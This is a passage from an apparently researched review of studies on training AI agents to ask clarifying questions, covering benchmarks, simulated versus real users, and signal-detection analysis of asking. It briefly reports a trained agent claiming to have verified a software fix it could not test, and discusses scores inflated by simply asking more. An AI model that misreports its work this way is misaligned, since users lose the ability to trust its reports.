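The two transfer scores in the middle column are inferred from the order of the labels on a chart in *HiL Bench*, Scale AI's copy of the paper. The text gives no figures for transfer and describes the gains as smaller but consistent. If the scores are right, slightly less than half of the improvement carried over in each direction: training on software raised the database score by 12 points, compared with 28 from training on databases, and training on databases raised the software score by 8 points, compared with 17 from training on software.

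In *HiL-Bench*, a blog post about the benchmark, Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues (2026) say their most important finding is that asking carried over from databases to software. In the paper, Trinh and colleagues conclude that asking for help is a general skill and that the trained model "learns to detect unresolvable uncertainty and act on it".

Several facts support the view that asking carried over between database and software tasks. The two kinds of task differ a good deal. A database agent finds gaps in the request, the table descriptions, the business documentation and the results of test queries, while a software agent finds them in the problem statement or the code. Contradictions are more than twice as common among the software blockers as among the database ones. General-purpose models that ask well about databases often ask badly about software, so skill at one doesn't automatically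 bring skill at the other. The training reward ignored the finished work, so the gain is unlikely to come from better programming.

The software test is small, though, with about 107 blockers across 30 tasks. If the untrained model found two of them, and 30% of its questions hit a blocker, its Ask-F1 would be about 4%. If the trained model found eight at the same precision, it would score 12%. Trinh and colleagues give no margin of error, and a difference of six blockers could change noticeably in a second run.

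This example also shows that Ask-F1 can rise without any improvement in judgement. The model asks about 7 questions before training and 27 afterwards, and the same share is useful both times. When a model starts out asking almost nothing, asking more is enough to raise the score. Trinh and colleagues report that training improved both precision and recall on the kind of task used in training, but they don't report the two separately for transfer.

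The test conditions also favour transfer. The database and software agents run in the same harness, SWE-Agent, and ask questions through the same ask_human tool. The same Llama model judges every question and rejects broad ones. An agent trained on databases would soon learn that the tool answers "How many seconds counts as a quick pit stop?" but not "Could you clarify the requirements?" This lesson is just as useful in the software tasks, but it is about how the tool behaves, and a real colleague would probably have answered the broader question too.

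Most importantly, neither the training tasks nor the test tasks include complete requests, so only the precision half of Ask-F1 tests whether the agent can tell when not to ask. An agent that had learned to ask roughly four narrow questions in every task could score well on both halves of the benchmark.

Trinh and colleagues could check this with tasks they already have. In another part of the study, they gave agents every missing answer at the start. Running the trained models on those complete versions would show how often they ask when nothing is missing. It would also help to give the untrained Qwen3 a strong instruction to ask questions, since the later experiments with Codex and Claude Code showed how much instructions alone can change scores on these tasks. Checking the effect of the shared harness would require a different test. *AM-Bench* (2026) provides 48 tasks that can run in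 more than one harness, each in several versions with different information removed. Nobody seems to have tested a model on it before and after training the model to ask.

The experiment is good evidence that a model trained to ask clarifying questions in one kind of agent task will also ask them in another, when the tool, the judge and the way information is missing stay the same. The claim that the skill is general goes well beyond this evidence.

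### From finding the faulty code to repairing it

Sun and colleagues used PPP to train their 36-billion-parameter agent on a shortened form of software repair, in which it could read the code but not edit it, and had to list the functions that needed changing. They then tested transfer to full repair on the first 100 issues of SWE-Bench Verified. The agent edited the code, and they ran the project's own tests to check whether the bug was gone.

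| Full repair | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Vague issues: success rate | 29% | about 36% |
| Vague issues: questions per task | 0.10 | 1.8 |
| Precise issues: success rate | 55.8% | about 53% |

In one published transcript, the agent works from a vague issue and knows only that removing a column from a time series gives a confusing error. It explores the code and tries to reproduce the error, but everything works. It then asks which sequence of operations led to the message. The simulated user replies that the error appears after someone changes the list of required columns and then removes one of them. With this information, the agent writes a correct fix. Training on single-sentence questions would not have taught the agent to ask partway through the work, after first trying to manage without asking.

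The higher success rate on vague issues probably comes mostly from the agent's questions. Training also made the agent better at finding the right functions, which could help it repair more bugs even without asking. But it got better at this on precise issues too, and its success rate on those didn't rise.

The gain is modest. Making the issues vague lowered the agent's score by about 27 points before training and about 17 after. The score on vague issues rose by seven points, but the gap also narrowed because the score on precise issues fell by three. With only 100 issues, chance could explain either change.

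Sun and colleagues report the share of sessions with at least one question only for the tasks on which they trained the agent. On vague requests, that share rose from 50% to 100% for locating functions and from 51% to 85% for web research. They say it stayed low on precise requests. This is the best evidence among these experiments that a trained agent can tell a vague request from a complete one, but it concerns familiar tasks. For full repair, they report the average number of questions on vague issues, which was higher than the 1.2 in the simpler task, and say that an even larger share of the questions were easy to answer. It would be more useful to know how often the agent interrupted users with precise issues, because needless questions there might account for some of the drop in success.

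Repairing functions is also similar to locating them, because finding the faulty code is the first part of any repair. The training issues come from a different collection, SWE-Gym, but Sun and colleagues made them vague in the same way, and the agent asks through the same kind of tool. A harder test would be to train the agent on software alone and try it on web research. Sun and colleagues have both environments but report no such test.

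They did vary the simulated user. The agent trained with GPT-5-Nano playing the user, and they then tested it with four other models in that role on the task of locating functions. Its accuracy stayed between 55% and 58%. The share of sessions that required little effort from the user ranged from 75% to 89%, compared with about 76% with the original simulator. The agent had therefore not merely adapted to one simulated user.

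### From a shop to an airline

Customer service tasks can test whether asking carries over when the tools and rules change but the job stays similar. In τ-bench, an agent uses software tools to handle requests from a simulated customer of a shop or an airline. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) made the customers' opening requests vague and added a second, much smaller model to the agent. After each tool call, this clarifier, which has 1.7 billion parameters, uses the result to determine whether to ask the customer something before the agent continues.

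They trained it with reinforcement learning on 500 shop conversations. The reward for a question Q with answer A is

R = [log P(G | x, Q, A) − log P(G | x)] / L,

where x is the conversation and the tool results so far, G is a written statement of what the customer really wants, and L is the length of that statement in tokens. P is the probability that the clarifier itself gives to the statement. The reward is positive if the exchange makes the true goal look more likely. If the clarifier keeps quiet, nothing changes and the reward is exactly zero. A pointless question tends to clutter the conversation and earn less than zero. The training therefore includes something that HiL-Bench's lacks, namely situations in which silence is the best choice.

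Deng and colleagues then tested the clarifier on 115 new shop tasks and 50 airline tasks, comparing it with two clarifiers trained with different rewards. The table gives the results with Qwen3-8B as the agent.

| Clarifier | Success, shop | Success, airline | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.5% | 14.3% | 0 |
| Untrained | 16.5% | 13.3% | 4.2 |
| Rewarded by a judge model for good questions | 18.3% | 8.0% | 2.9 |
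| Rewarded for P(G) after the answer only | 15.6% | 10.0% | 2.4 |
| Rewarded for the change in P(G) | 18.3% | 17.3% | 1.3 |

The clarifier trained on the judge's ratings and the one trained on the full reward were equally successful on shop tasks, the kind they were trained on. On airline tasks, the first cut the agent's success rate to little more than half of what the agent achieved alone, while the second raised it. What a model carries over to a new kind of task can therefore depend on details of the reward that make little difference on the original one.

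Training reduced the number of questions from 4.2 per task to 1.3, and the airline results improved. The improvement therefore did not come from a greater readiness to ask.

The researchers repeated the test with four other agents, none of which had any further training. All five agents did better on airline tasks with the clarifier, by 2 to 12 points, and their average score rose from 24.5% to 29.9%. On shop tasks the average rose from 22.8% to 24.2%. (Deng and colleagues report an overall gain of 3.7 points, but the scores in their table give an average of 3.4.) It would be strange if training on shop conversations helped more with airline tasks than with shop tasks. There were only 50 airline tasks, so a gain of 5.4 points is fewer than three tasks per agent. The training also explains little of the largest gain, since DeepSeek-V3.2 gained 12 points with the trained clarifier and 10 with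 an untrained one based on Qwen3-8B. However, the untrained clarifier made three of the other four agents worse, so the trained clarifier's improvement of all five is some evidence that the training helped.

A clarifier could also do little to help the weakest agents. Qwen3-8B solved just 20% of the shop tasks and 16% of the airline tasks even when it had the customer's complete wishes from the start, so most of its failures were not due to missing information. The more capable DeepSeek models gained more on average, probably because they could act on what the customer told them.

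A separate clarifier appeals to developers because they can train it once and attach it to different agents. But the test keeps the benchmark, the form of the conversation and the moment for asking the same. A clarifier designed to use the result of a shop's order lookup can also interpret an airline's booking lookup, but it is unclear whether it could interpret a failed software test.

### Environments left out of the training

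UserRL (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) is a framework containing a set of environments in which an agent has to get information from a simulated user. *CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used four of them. Its training included Travel, a planning task, and Turtle, a puzzle game. It held out Intention, which gives credit for each missing detail the agent uncovers, and Telepathy, in which the agent has to guess what the user is thinking of.

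Their own method, CLEAT, starts from a point about the value of a question that matters for any move to a new task. The value-of-information rule assumes that the model makes the best possible use of the answer. Real models don't, so CLEAT measures what a question is worth to the model as it is. In their notation,

g(h, z) = Q(h, z) − V(h),

where h is the conversation so far, V(h) is the model's expected success if it carries on in its own way, and Q(h, z) is its expected success if it first asks about z. The training software estimates both by running several continuations from the same point with the same hidden goal.

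Suppose an agent succeeds in 50% of continuations when it carries on without asking and 70% when it first asks about the budget. The question's value is then 0.2. If training makes the agent ask about the budget unprompted, it may succeed in 69% of cases without being told to ask, so the extra question adds almost nothing. The question also adds nothing if training leaves the agent unable to use the answer. The same question can therefore have different values in familiar and unfamiliar tasks, even when the gap in the request is equally serious. ClarifyCoder's contradictory problems seem to be an example.

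The table compares CLEAT with other ways of making Qwen3-4B ask, with results averaged over three runs. ReAct and CLAM do not train the model. ReAct has it reason before each action, and CLAM makes it ask when an ambiguity score passes a threshold. The Intention column counts credits, not percentages.

| Method | Travel (in training) | Telepathy (held out) | Intention (held out) |
|---|---|---|---|
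| Untrained model | 26.7% | 49.1% | 185.5 |
| ReAct | 28.7% | 53.7% | 192.2 |
| CLAM | 46.2% | 20.3% | 200.0 |
| Fine-tuning on examples | 50.5% | 39.0% | 198.3 |
| GRPO, rewarded for success | 42.3% | 54.9% | 196.4 |
| CLEAT | 63.7% | 57.7% | 209.2 |

Fine-tuning on examples nearly doubled the Travel score but lowered the Telepathy score by 10 points. A model that imitates good questions about travel may keep asking similar ones in a guessing game, where it needs to narrow down the possibilities. Reinforcement learning with GRPO raised the Travel score less but didn't lower the Telepathy score. These results fit the common view that imitation carries over less well than trial and error, but on Intention the two methods scored about the same.

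Prompting sometimes did about as well as training, or better. ReAct came within about a point of GRPO on Telepathy, and CLAM beat both GRPO and fine-tuning on Intention. Of the methods in the table, only CLEAT clearly beat the best method without training in the held-out environments, by 4 points in one and 9 credits in the other. Most experiments on transfer don't compare training with prompting, and these results suggest that a well-chosen prompt might have produced some of their gains.

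CLEAT's held-out scores in the table also need careful interpretation, because they measure a whole system rather than the model alone. At test time, one fixed component lists the things the model could ask about, another turns the chosen item into a question, and a trained controller decides whether asking is worthwhile. Huang and colleagues found that removing the controller lowered scores by 0.4 to 6.1 points in the six settings where they tried it, so the model itself had learned a good deal. Intention is also fairly close to the rest of the material, since it resembles IN3, a benchmark that was not held out.

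On IN3, the untrained model chose correctly between asking and proceeding 65.7% of the time. The model trained with GRPO did so 66.1% of the time, although GRPO had raised its success on Travel by more than 15 points. CLEAT reached 84.0%. Rewarding success can therefore make a model much better at a task that depends on asking questions while barely improving its ability to recognise which requests need one.

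## Does asking learned from simulated users work with real people?

Nearly all the models described so far were trained to ask clarifying questions using simulated users, and most of the tests used simulated users too. Training with people would be far too slow and expensive. A single small assistant took about 100,000 conversations to train in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026).

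Simulated users are easier to question than real people. In HiL-Bench and PPP, the simulated user has the complete request and answers any question that matches something in it. It doesn't tire, forget or change its mind. It also stays silent until the agent asks, whereas a person can see the work going wrong and step in.

A model can therefore learn habits that work only with a simulated user. For example, if the hidden version of a bug report lists the exact steps that caused a crash, an agent that asks for the steps gets them at once and learns to ask for them. A real user may not remember the steps and might need half an hour to reproduce the crash. The agent also learns little about how many questions a person will put up with. Under HiL-Bench's scheme, an agent can increase its reward by continuing to ask as long as about one question in six succeeds, because the simulated user answers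 the sixth as readily as the first. If the hidden request never changes, the agent also has no reason to check later that an early answer still holds.

Some newer simulators remove one or two of these limits. *Don't Guess, Just Ask* (2026), a benchmark for software development, gives its simulated users personas based on recorded sessions between developers and coding agents, including a "Vague Requester" and a "Mind Changer", but these users still answer from a complete requirements document. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues let the simulated user end the conversation. To check this behavior, nine annotators read recorded conversations as if they were the user and judged whether a person would have left at the same point. This was only a mild test of patience, because the annotators read finished conversations rather than taking part in them.

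### How simulated customers differ from real ones

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), several of whom helped develop PPP, compared real and simulated users in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*. They used τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark on which Deng and colleagues tested their clarifier. They recruited 451 people to play the customer in 165 tasks and compared them with 31 simulators, using GPT-5.2 as the agent throughout. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of the tasks with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, succeeding in as many as 77.8% of the tasks.

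The simulated customers tended to volunteer more information than real ones. In one illustration, a simulator opens with a full name, an email address, an order number and a date, while a real customer writes "Hi, I need help with a return under Sarah". About 29% of people's messages were short, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. People also complained when things went badly, whereas simulators often politely tried another approach.

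The simulators used to train models to ask questions can have a different fault. CollabLLM's simulated user is designed to start with a vague request, so a model could learn that opening messages always leave something out and that the user will gladly supply it. Real customers vary much more in how much they leave out and how willingly they answer, so gains measured with simulated customers, including the gains from Deng and colleagues' clarifier, may not hold with people.

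Better instructions don't easily make simulated users more realistic. Zhou and colleagues rewrote GPT-5-mini's prompt to reflect what they had learned about people. Some of its behaviour became more lifelike, but its overall likeness score, on a scale from 0 to 100, fell from 70.9 to 64.6. The best simulator scored 76.0, while one group of people compared with another scored 92.7.

Their participants came from one mostly English-speaking American population. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) used the same benchmark with people from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, and also concludes that simulated users are unreliable substitutes for real ones.

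### PPP with other simulated users

An easier check is to test the agent with a different simulator. The PPP agent's task score barely changed when Sun and colleagues replaced GPT-5-Nano, the simulator used in training, with each of four other models. Its score for sparing the user effort varied more, and was lowest with GPT-4o and highest with GPT-5. Some of this variation may come from differences in grading, because each simulator also rates how hard the agent's questions are to answer.

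However, all five simulators are OpenAI models that are given the same complete issue and answer in the same cooperative way, so they differ much less from one another than people do.

Sun and colleagues also tested whether the agent could adapt to new preferences about questions. They defined 20, trained the agent on 12 and held out the other eight. The average score on the held-out preferences rose during training. When the researchers removed the reward for following preferences, the score rose at first and then fell after about 100 training steps. For a user who wanted every question in JSON, a structured data format, the score fell from about 1.0 to 0.3.

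But the eight held-out preferences are all about what a question should look like or contain. One user accepts only Italian, another wants capital letters throughout, and others want no commas, exactly three sentences or a joke. All the preferences about whether and when to ask, such as no questions at all or only after a serious attempt, were used in training. The result therefore shows that the agent can follow new instructions about wording, but it provides little evidence about whether the agent would ask less often with a new kind of impatient user.

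### PPP with programmers

Sun and colleagues had 33 people with programming experience repair software with the PPP agent, its untrained base model Seed-OSS-36B, or GPT-5, without telling them which agent they had. The study covered 100 issues with each agent, for a total of 300 sessions. Each session began with a short message, and the participant could then answer the agent's questions or make further requests.

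The PPP agent asked at least one question in 98% of its sessions, compared with 35% for the other two agents, its base model and GPT-5. Participants thought it asked about the right number of questions in 79% of sessions, and often said the other two asked too few. Its average overall rating was 3.75, compared with 3.45 for the base model and 3.79 for GPT-5. These figures suggest that people welcome more questions than untrained agents ask, at least when the opening message is short. The study had no sessions with complete opening requests, so it didn't test whether the agent would bother people who had already explained everything.

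The PPP agent resolved 71% of the problems and its base model 70%, so the higher rating didn't come from more successful repairs. GPT-5 resolved 85%. With simulated users and vague issues, training had raised the success rate on full repairs from 29% to about 36%. One likely reason for the difference is that the simulated user gave information only in reply to a question, so an agent that didn't ask had to guess. The participants could see the agent going wrong and correct it, so a missed question did less harm. The two tests may also have judged success differently.

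Participants complained that the PPP agent sometimes asked too many questions, or ones that were too general or repetitive, and that it sometimes got stuck in loops when they couldn't supply a detail. Training with the simulator may have encouraged these habits. The agent also asked more high-effort questions than the other two agents, although such questions had remained rare in training. Sun and colleagues say this is partly because simulated effort differs from real effort. The simulator rates a question as low-effort if the complete issue contains the answer, but a person still has to find the answer and write a reply.

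These difficulties arose even though the participants, like the simulated user, could see the full issue and the correct fix. Someone reporting a bug usually has neither, so people who had encountered the bugs themselves would probably leave more questions unanswered. The agent was trained only to locate functions, and the participants used it for full repair, which is a different but closely related task.

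### CollabLLM with writers

Wu and colleagues tested CollabLLM with 201 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. Each participant wrote a blog post, a piece of fiction or a personal statement with one of three assistants: CollabLLM, the original Llama-3.1-8B, or the same Llama model with a prompt that encouraged questions. Participants made notes on their topic, then exchanged at least eight messages with the assistant and rated the document and the interaction from 1 to 10.

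The paper reports 17.6% higher user satisfaction and 10.4% less time spent than with the original Llama. The satisfaction figure appears to be the percentage-point difference in top ratings, not a 17.6% rise in the average rating, because 56.9% of CollabLLM's users rated their document "very good", compared with 39.3% of Llama's.

The averages differ much less. In an account for Microsoft, Wu and colleagues compare CollabLLM with the best baseline on each measure. CollabLLM scored 0.12 points higher for document quality and 0.14 points higher for the interaction, and it saved 129 seconds. With only about 67 people per assistant, chance could easily produce rating gaps of that size.

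The comparison with the prompted Llama is more useful for judging what training adds. CollabLLM's users finished in 15.6% less time than the prompted model's users, one of whom complained that the model "asked me the same questions over and over". Training therefore seems to have made the questions less wasteful than prompting did, though one CollabLLM user also had to repeat information they had already given.

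The study is a weak test of whether asking transfers to new kinds of task. Participants wrote documents, which is one of CollabLLM's three training tasks, although the training used articles and the study added fiction and personal statements. Wu and colleagues trained four variants and don't say which one the participants used, or whether it was trained on documents. If it was trained on coding, the result would be evidence of transfer to a new kind of task. If it was trained on documents, the study shows only that the behaviour carries over from simulated to real users.

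The study's rules also made people behave more like the simulated users. Participants were asked not to paste in all their notes at once and to make a genuine effort to answer the assistant's questions, and they could not finish the job in fewer than eight exchanges. People writing for themselves might well have pasted in their notes, which would have answered many of the questions in advance. One important difference from the simulator was that participants had only a rough plan, while the simulator had a finished article as its target.

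### Training with more realistic users

Suh and colleagues tested directly how much the simulator matters. They trained copies of the same assistant, Qwen2.5-3B, with the same reward and changed only the simulated user. Two judge models scored each conversation for general helpfulness. The study compared four simulators, all built from the same 14-billion-parameter Qwen model:

- The basic role-play user follows instructions taken from CollabLLM.
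- A second version starts with a real person's opening message and then continues as the first does.
- A third adds varied personas, such as an impatient user or one who makes many typing errors.
- The fine-tuned user learned to imitate the user's side of about 269,000 real conversations with chatbots.

The researchers then paired each trained assistant with simulators that weren't used in its training. The first two columns of results below show its improvement over the untrained assistant on a scale from 0 to 100. The third shows how often it beat the untrained assistant on WildBench, a set of tasks from real chatbot conversations, and the last shows how often people preferred it.

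| Simulated user in training | Gain with basic role-play user | Gain with fine-tuned user | Wins on WildBench | Preferred by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic role-play | 20.0 | 12.0 | 55.4% | 50.6% |
| Role-play, real opening message | 19.1 | 17.3 | 59.9% | Not tested |
| Role-play, varied personas | 19.1 | 19.4 | 61.3% | Not tested |
| Fine-tuned on real users | 20.2 | 21.6 | 68.4% | 58.1% |

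All four assistants look almost equally good when tested with the basic role-play user, and differ only when tested with a different user. The assistant trained with the basic role-play user lost two fifths of its gain when tested with the fine-tuned user, while the one trained with the fine-tuned user kept nearly all of its gain with the basic role-play user. PPP's check with five similar simulators could have missed this kind of weakness.

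In the test with people, 283 participants did writing tasks like those in CollabLLM's study. They saw replies from two assistants side by side, chose the better one and continued from there for at least five turns. The assistant trained with a basic role-playing user did no better than the untrained one, and the 95% confidence interval for its win rate was 46.5% to 54.9%. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned user beat both, with a 57.3% win rate against the role-play version.

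Increasing the model's size from 14 billion to 32 billion parameters brought no significant gain with role-play either, but with fine-tuning it raised the win rate on WildBench from 68.4% to 75.0%. A more capable model apparently learns more from real conversations, while prompting alone only makes it imitate a user more fluently.

These results seem to conflict with CollabLLM's, since both groups used nearly the same role-play instructions. But CollabLLM started from a larger model and had a different reward, which included the quality of the finished document and a score for interactivity. CollabLLM's users also judged whole conversations, while Suh and colleagues had people choose between single replies, which may put clarifying questions at a disadvantage. Suh and colleagues didn't measure how often any assistant asked questions, so an assistant that had learned to ask useful ones could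 have lost votes because of them.

The study is therefore strong evidence that success with a role-play user can fail to carry over to people, but only indirect evidence about asking clarifying questions. The fine-tuned user's advantage was largest in creative writing and role-playing, and was not significant in mathematics or coding. Better simulators may matter less when there is a clear way to test the finished work.

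A simulator that is realistic for one kind of task may also be unrealistic for another. Zhou and colleagues tested four models fine-tuned to imitate people, which scored between 46.9 and 67.2 for likeness to real customers, below the best general-purpose models. One of the four, trained on the same collection of chatbot conversations that Suh and colleagues used, sometimes introduced itself as the customer-service agent when it was supposed to play the customer. Developers who want to train agents for customer service or software repair may therefore need recordings of real users in those settings, which are much scarcer than ordinary chats.

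### Satisfied users check less

Even real users' ratings can mislead. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people everyday decisions such as choosing a smart lock or planning a trip. Half of them first answered two clarifying questions. Each person received one correct recommendation and two that broke a stated requirement. In one case, the user needed a lock installed within a week. The assistant asked whether they wanted to install it themselves and followed the answer, but recommended a lock that would take two weeks to arrive.

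The people who had answered questions were more satisfied and felt better understood. They spent less time reading the recommendations (55 seconds on average vs. 81). They accepted more of the correct ones unchanged (76% vs. 61%), but also more of the faulty ones (52% vs. 39%). Some of the extra acceptance is reasonable, because the questions let the assistant match people's preferences, while the other group got one of two options at random.

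Better matching doesn't seem to be the whole explanation. Within the group that answered questions, people pointed out the error in 23% of cases when it concerned something the assistant had asked about, compared with 37% when it concerned something else. Being asked about a topic, such as installation, seems to have reassured people that the assistant had dealt with it.

Zheng and colleagues used prepared questions and answers, not a model trained to ask, so the size of the effect may differ with PPP or CollabLLM. But the PPP and CollabLLM studies both relied heavily on ratings from people who had just answered an assistant's questions. Participants in the PPP study reported that the trained agent sometimes claimed to have verified a fix when it couldn't run the tests. A user reassured by the agent's questions might not have noticed.

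## Does training transfer the ability to notice gaps, or only a readiness to ask?

When a trained model asks more questions on an unfamiliar task, it may have become better at recognising missing information. It may also need less evidence of a gap before it asks. The model may already have been able to tell clear requests from unclear ones before training, which then only taught it to act on the difference. Or it may have learned to ask whenever a particular tool or format appears.

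| Explanation | Ask rate on a new task | False-ask rate on a new task | What else should hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better recognition | Rises | Stays low or falls | The untrained model can't tell the requests apart, even when told to judge them |
| Lower threshold | Rises | Rises too | A plain instruction to ask has much the same effect |
| Release of an existing ability | Rises | Stays low | The untrained model can already tell the requests apart when told to judge them |
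| Habit tied to a format | Rises only in the familiar format | Rises, if at all, only in the familiar format | A new tool or prompt removes the gain, even when the gaps are familiar |

Training may teach a model to notice gaps better, or it may make the model readier to ask about gaps it could already notice. Both explanations predict the same two rates, so only a test of the model before this training can tell them apart. Both could be partly true.

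### Sensitivity and threshold

Psychologists use signal detection theory to separate how well people can tell two things apart from how readily they say yes. Applied here, the theory assumes that every request gives the model some amount of evidence that information is missing. The evidence is stronger on average for unclear requests, but the two groups overlap, and the model asks whenever the evidence passes its threshold. If the evidence follows a normal distribution with the same spread in both groups, then

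d′ = z(ask rate) − z(false-ask rate)

c = −[z(ask rate) + z(false-ask rate)] / 2.

The function z turns a percentage into standard deviations, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. Sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the averages of the two groups, and a model with a d′ of 0 can't tell them apart. The threshold, c, is lower for a model that asks more readily.

Suppose a model asks on 69% of unclear requests and 31% of clear ones. Its sensitivity (d′) is 1 and its response bias (c) is 0. If training lowers the model's threshold for asking by half a standard deviation and changes nothing else, the rates become 84% and 50%. The ask rate on unclear requests has risen by 15 points, but d′ is still 1.

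Balanced accuracy separates the ability to notice gaps from the readiness to ask less well than d′ does. A model that also has a d′ of 1 but is very reluctant to ask might do so on 16% of unclear requests and 2% of clear ones. Its balanced accuracy would be 57%, compared with 69% for the model in the example, even though both are equally good at telling the requests apart.

### CollabLLM on questions about stories

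The table applies the formulas to the rates that Wu and colleagues published for Abg-CoQA. They don't report d′ or c themselves.

| Model | Ask rate | False-ask rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, untrained | 16.3% | 9.6% | 0.32 | 1.14 |
| CollabLLM, trained on coding | 52.8% | 27.7% | 0.66 | 0.26 |
| GPT-4o | 15.4% | 4.4% | 0.69 | 1.36 |

Training greatly lowered the model's threshold for asking and also doubled d′, which measures how well it distinguishes ambiguous questions from clear ones. If only the threshold had moved, a model that asked on 52.8% of the ambiguous questions would have asked on about 40% of the clear ones, not 27.7%. So training seems to have made the model both readier to ask and somewhat better at recognizing ambiguity.

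GPT-4o seldom asked, but it distinguished ambiguous questions from clear ones as well as CollabLLM did, as measured by d′. If its threshold had been low enough to ask on 52.8% of the ambiguous questions, it would have asked on about 27% of the clear ones, almost exactly as CollabLLM did. CollabLLM's higher balanced accuracy therefore comes from its lower threshold for asking.

The rise in d′ is less certain than the fall in c. With 123 ambiguous and 932 clear questions, the 95% interval for the rise runs from about zero to 0.7, whereas the fall in c is far too large to be chance. (This treats the two models' results as independent. They answered the same questions, so the true interval may be narrower.)

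The comparison also assumes that the evidence varies equally widely among clear and ambiguous questions. If it varied about one and a half times as widely among the clear ones, a lower threshold alone could explain the whole change. That is possible here, because the clear questions are a mixed group, and some look unclear without the earlier conversation. Doubtful labels also make every model's d′ look smaller than it is.

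AskBench's model, trained on mathematics and medicine, more clearly lowered its threshold for asking. On IN3, it asked about more of the vague instructions and many more of the clear ones after training. Its sensitivity (d′) went from about 1.9 to 1.7, while its threshold (c) fell from about 0.6 to −0.5. (I added half a question to each count because the untrained model never asked about a clear instruction, and z(0) is infinite.) There were probably only 25 instructions, so the exact values are unreliable, but they don't suggest that the model got better at recognizing vague instructions.

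A lower threshold for asking can't explain every result. Deng and colleagues' clarifier asked far fewer questions after training and still did better on airline tasks, so it had learned something about which questions were worth asking.

### DialogGRPO on trivia

Zhang, Bao and colleagues give no false-ask rate for AmbigQA, but their other figures imply one. With the ask rate on ambiguous questions as the recall R, rearranging the F1 formula gives the precision:

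P = F1 × R / (2R − F1).

About 64% of the questions on which the trained Gemma3-27B asked for clarification were ambiguous (0.447 × 0.344 / (0.688 − 0.447)). For the trained Qwen3.5-27B, the figure is about 68%. A model that asked at random would have a precision of about 51%, the share of ambiguous questions in AmbigQA's development set. Both trained models did better than that, though not by much.

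With that share of ambiguous questions, Gemma's false-ask rate is about 20% and Qwen's is about 8%, which gives both models a d′ of roughly 0.4. Gemma asked for clarification on about twice as many of the ambiguous questions as Qwen did, but this seems to be almost entirely because Gemma has a lower threshold for asking, rather than because its training transferred better.

These estimates depend on what share of the questions is counted as ambiguous. In Su and Cardie's sample from AmbigQA, 57.5% were ambiguous. With that share, d′ falls to between 0.2 and 0.3 for both models.

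Rounding changes the trained models' calculated precision by a point or two at most, but it makes the formula useless for the untrained models. Before training, Gemma's ask rate was 1.1% and its F1 score was 2.2%, so 2R − F1 is zero. Allowing for rounding, its precision could be anything from under 20% to 100%. The figures therefore cannot show whether training made the models better at telling the questions apart, or whether they could already do so this well but rarely asked.

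### How much could AmbigQA show?

A d′ of 0.4 is low, but training on AmbigQA itself doesn't produce a much higher one. Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Gemma 2 9B on AmbigQA questions in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*. They found some of the annotated readings implausible, so they kept only questions on which Gemini 2.0 Flash agreed with the human label. On new questions filtered the same way, the trained model asked for clarification on 40.3% of the ambiguous ones and 26.5% of the clear ones. That gives a d′ of 0.38, about the same as for DialogGRPO's models, which never trained on AmbigQA.

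The comparison is rough because Gemma 2 9B is a smaller and older model, and its training rewarded good answers and penalized questions instead of rewarding agreement with the labels. The published rates are also averages over several penalties for asking a question, which tends to lower d′.

Berant and colleagues also worked out, with hindsight, which action would have earned the highest reward on each question. This ideal policy asked about only 35.8% of the ambiguous questions and 20.0% of the clear ones, for a d′ of 0.48. The best action can reasonably differ from the label for several reasons. The trained model's final answers to ambiguous questions scored only about 20 out of 100 for overlap with the correct ones. If a model can't correctly say how many basketball championships either Louisville's men's or women's team has won, asking which team the user means doesn't help. The model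 could also list answers for several readings instead of asking, and when asking carried no penalty, even a slight benefit made it worthwhile.

A model could follow the labels more closely than the hindsight policy does by accepting a lower reward, so the policy isn't a strict limit. It does suggest that a model might look mediocre on AmbigQA even if its skill at noticing missing information had transferred.

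### What an instruction achieves

VagueBench directly compares training with prompting, but only on the kind of task used in training. The mild prompt allowed Qwen3.5-27B to ask the user questions, one at a time, when it thought this necessary. UoT (Uncertainty of Thoughts) leaves the model unchanged but uses extra computation to decide whether to ask. The table shows results for requests that hide the user's goal but keep the details. The last column gives the average number of missing pieces of information recovered per turn of questioning.

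| Version of Qwen3.5-27B | Ask rate | False-ask rate | d′ | Pieces per turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1.6% | 1.6% | 0 | 0.08 |
| With the prompt | 38.4% | 42.8% | −0.1 | 0.22 |
| With UoT | 58.8% | 56.4% | 0.1 | 0.45 |
| Fine-tuned on the best conversations | 82.0% | 6.4% | 2.4 | 0.64 |
| Trained with DialogGRPO | 88.4% | 5.2% | 2.8 | 0.76 |

The prompted model asked slightly more often about complete requests than about vague ones. The prompt made it more willing to ask, but the model showed no sign that it could tell when asking was needed. These false-ask rates don't support the conclusion Zhang, Bao and colleagues draw from the jump to 38.4%, that the ability to ask is "suppressed rather than absent".

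Training did teach models to notice gaps on VagueBench, which is the best evidence that a model can learn this as well as a readiness to ask. Most of the ability came from plain fine-tuning. It is unclear exactly what the models learned to recognise, because DialogGRPO's d′ falls from 2.8 on VagueBench to about 0.4 on AmbigQA. AmbigQA's own limits explain some of the fall, but its less visible kind of ambiguity probably explains more.

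Part of the high d′ may come from how the researchers built the dataset. Users wrote the complete requests and a language model rewrote the vague ones, so differences in style could help a model tell them apart.

A model could also learn to ask whenever a request has many possible answers, even if it has no gap. *Diversity is Not Ambiguity* classes a request as unambiguous if all its acceptable answers are compatible, however many there are. Someone who wants a name for a cat, for example, would accept any of hundreds. Such a model would ask needlessly here, so requests like this would be a good test of whether a model recognises gaps.

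### Could the models already tell?

Su and Cardie found that models recognise ambiguity when told to judge it, yet almost never ask clarifying questions. This is the main behavioural evidence that training releases an ability models already have. They blame training that rewards direct answers, which would teach a model not to ask even when it detects ambiguity. Giving the models relevant Wikipedia passages made them ask even less, apparently because the passages made the question look answerable.

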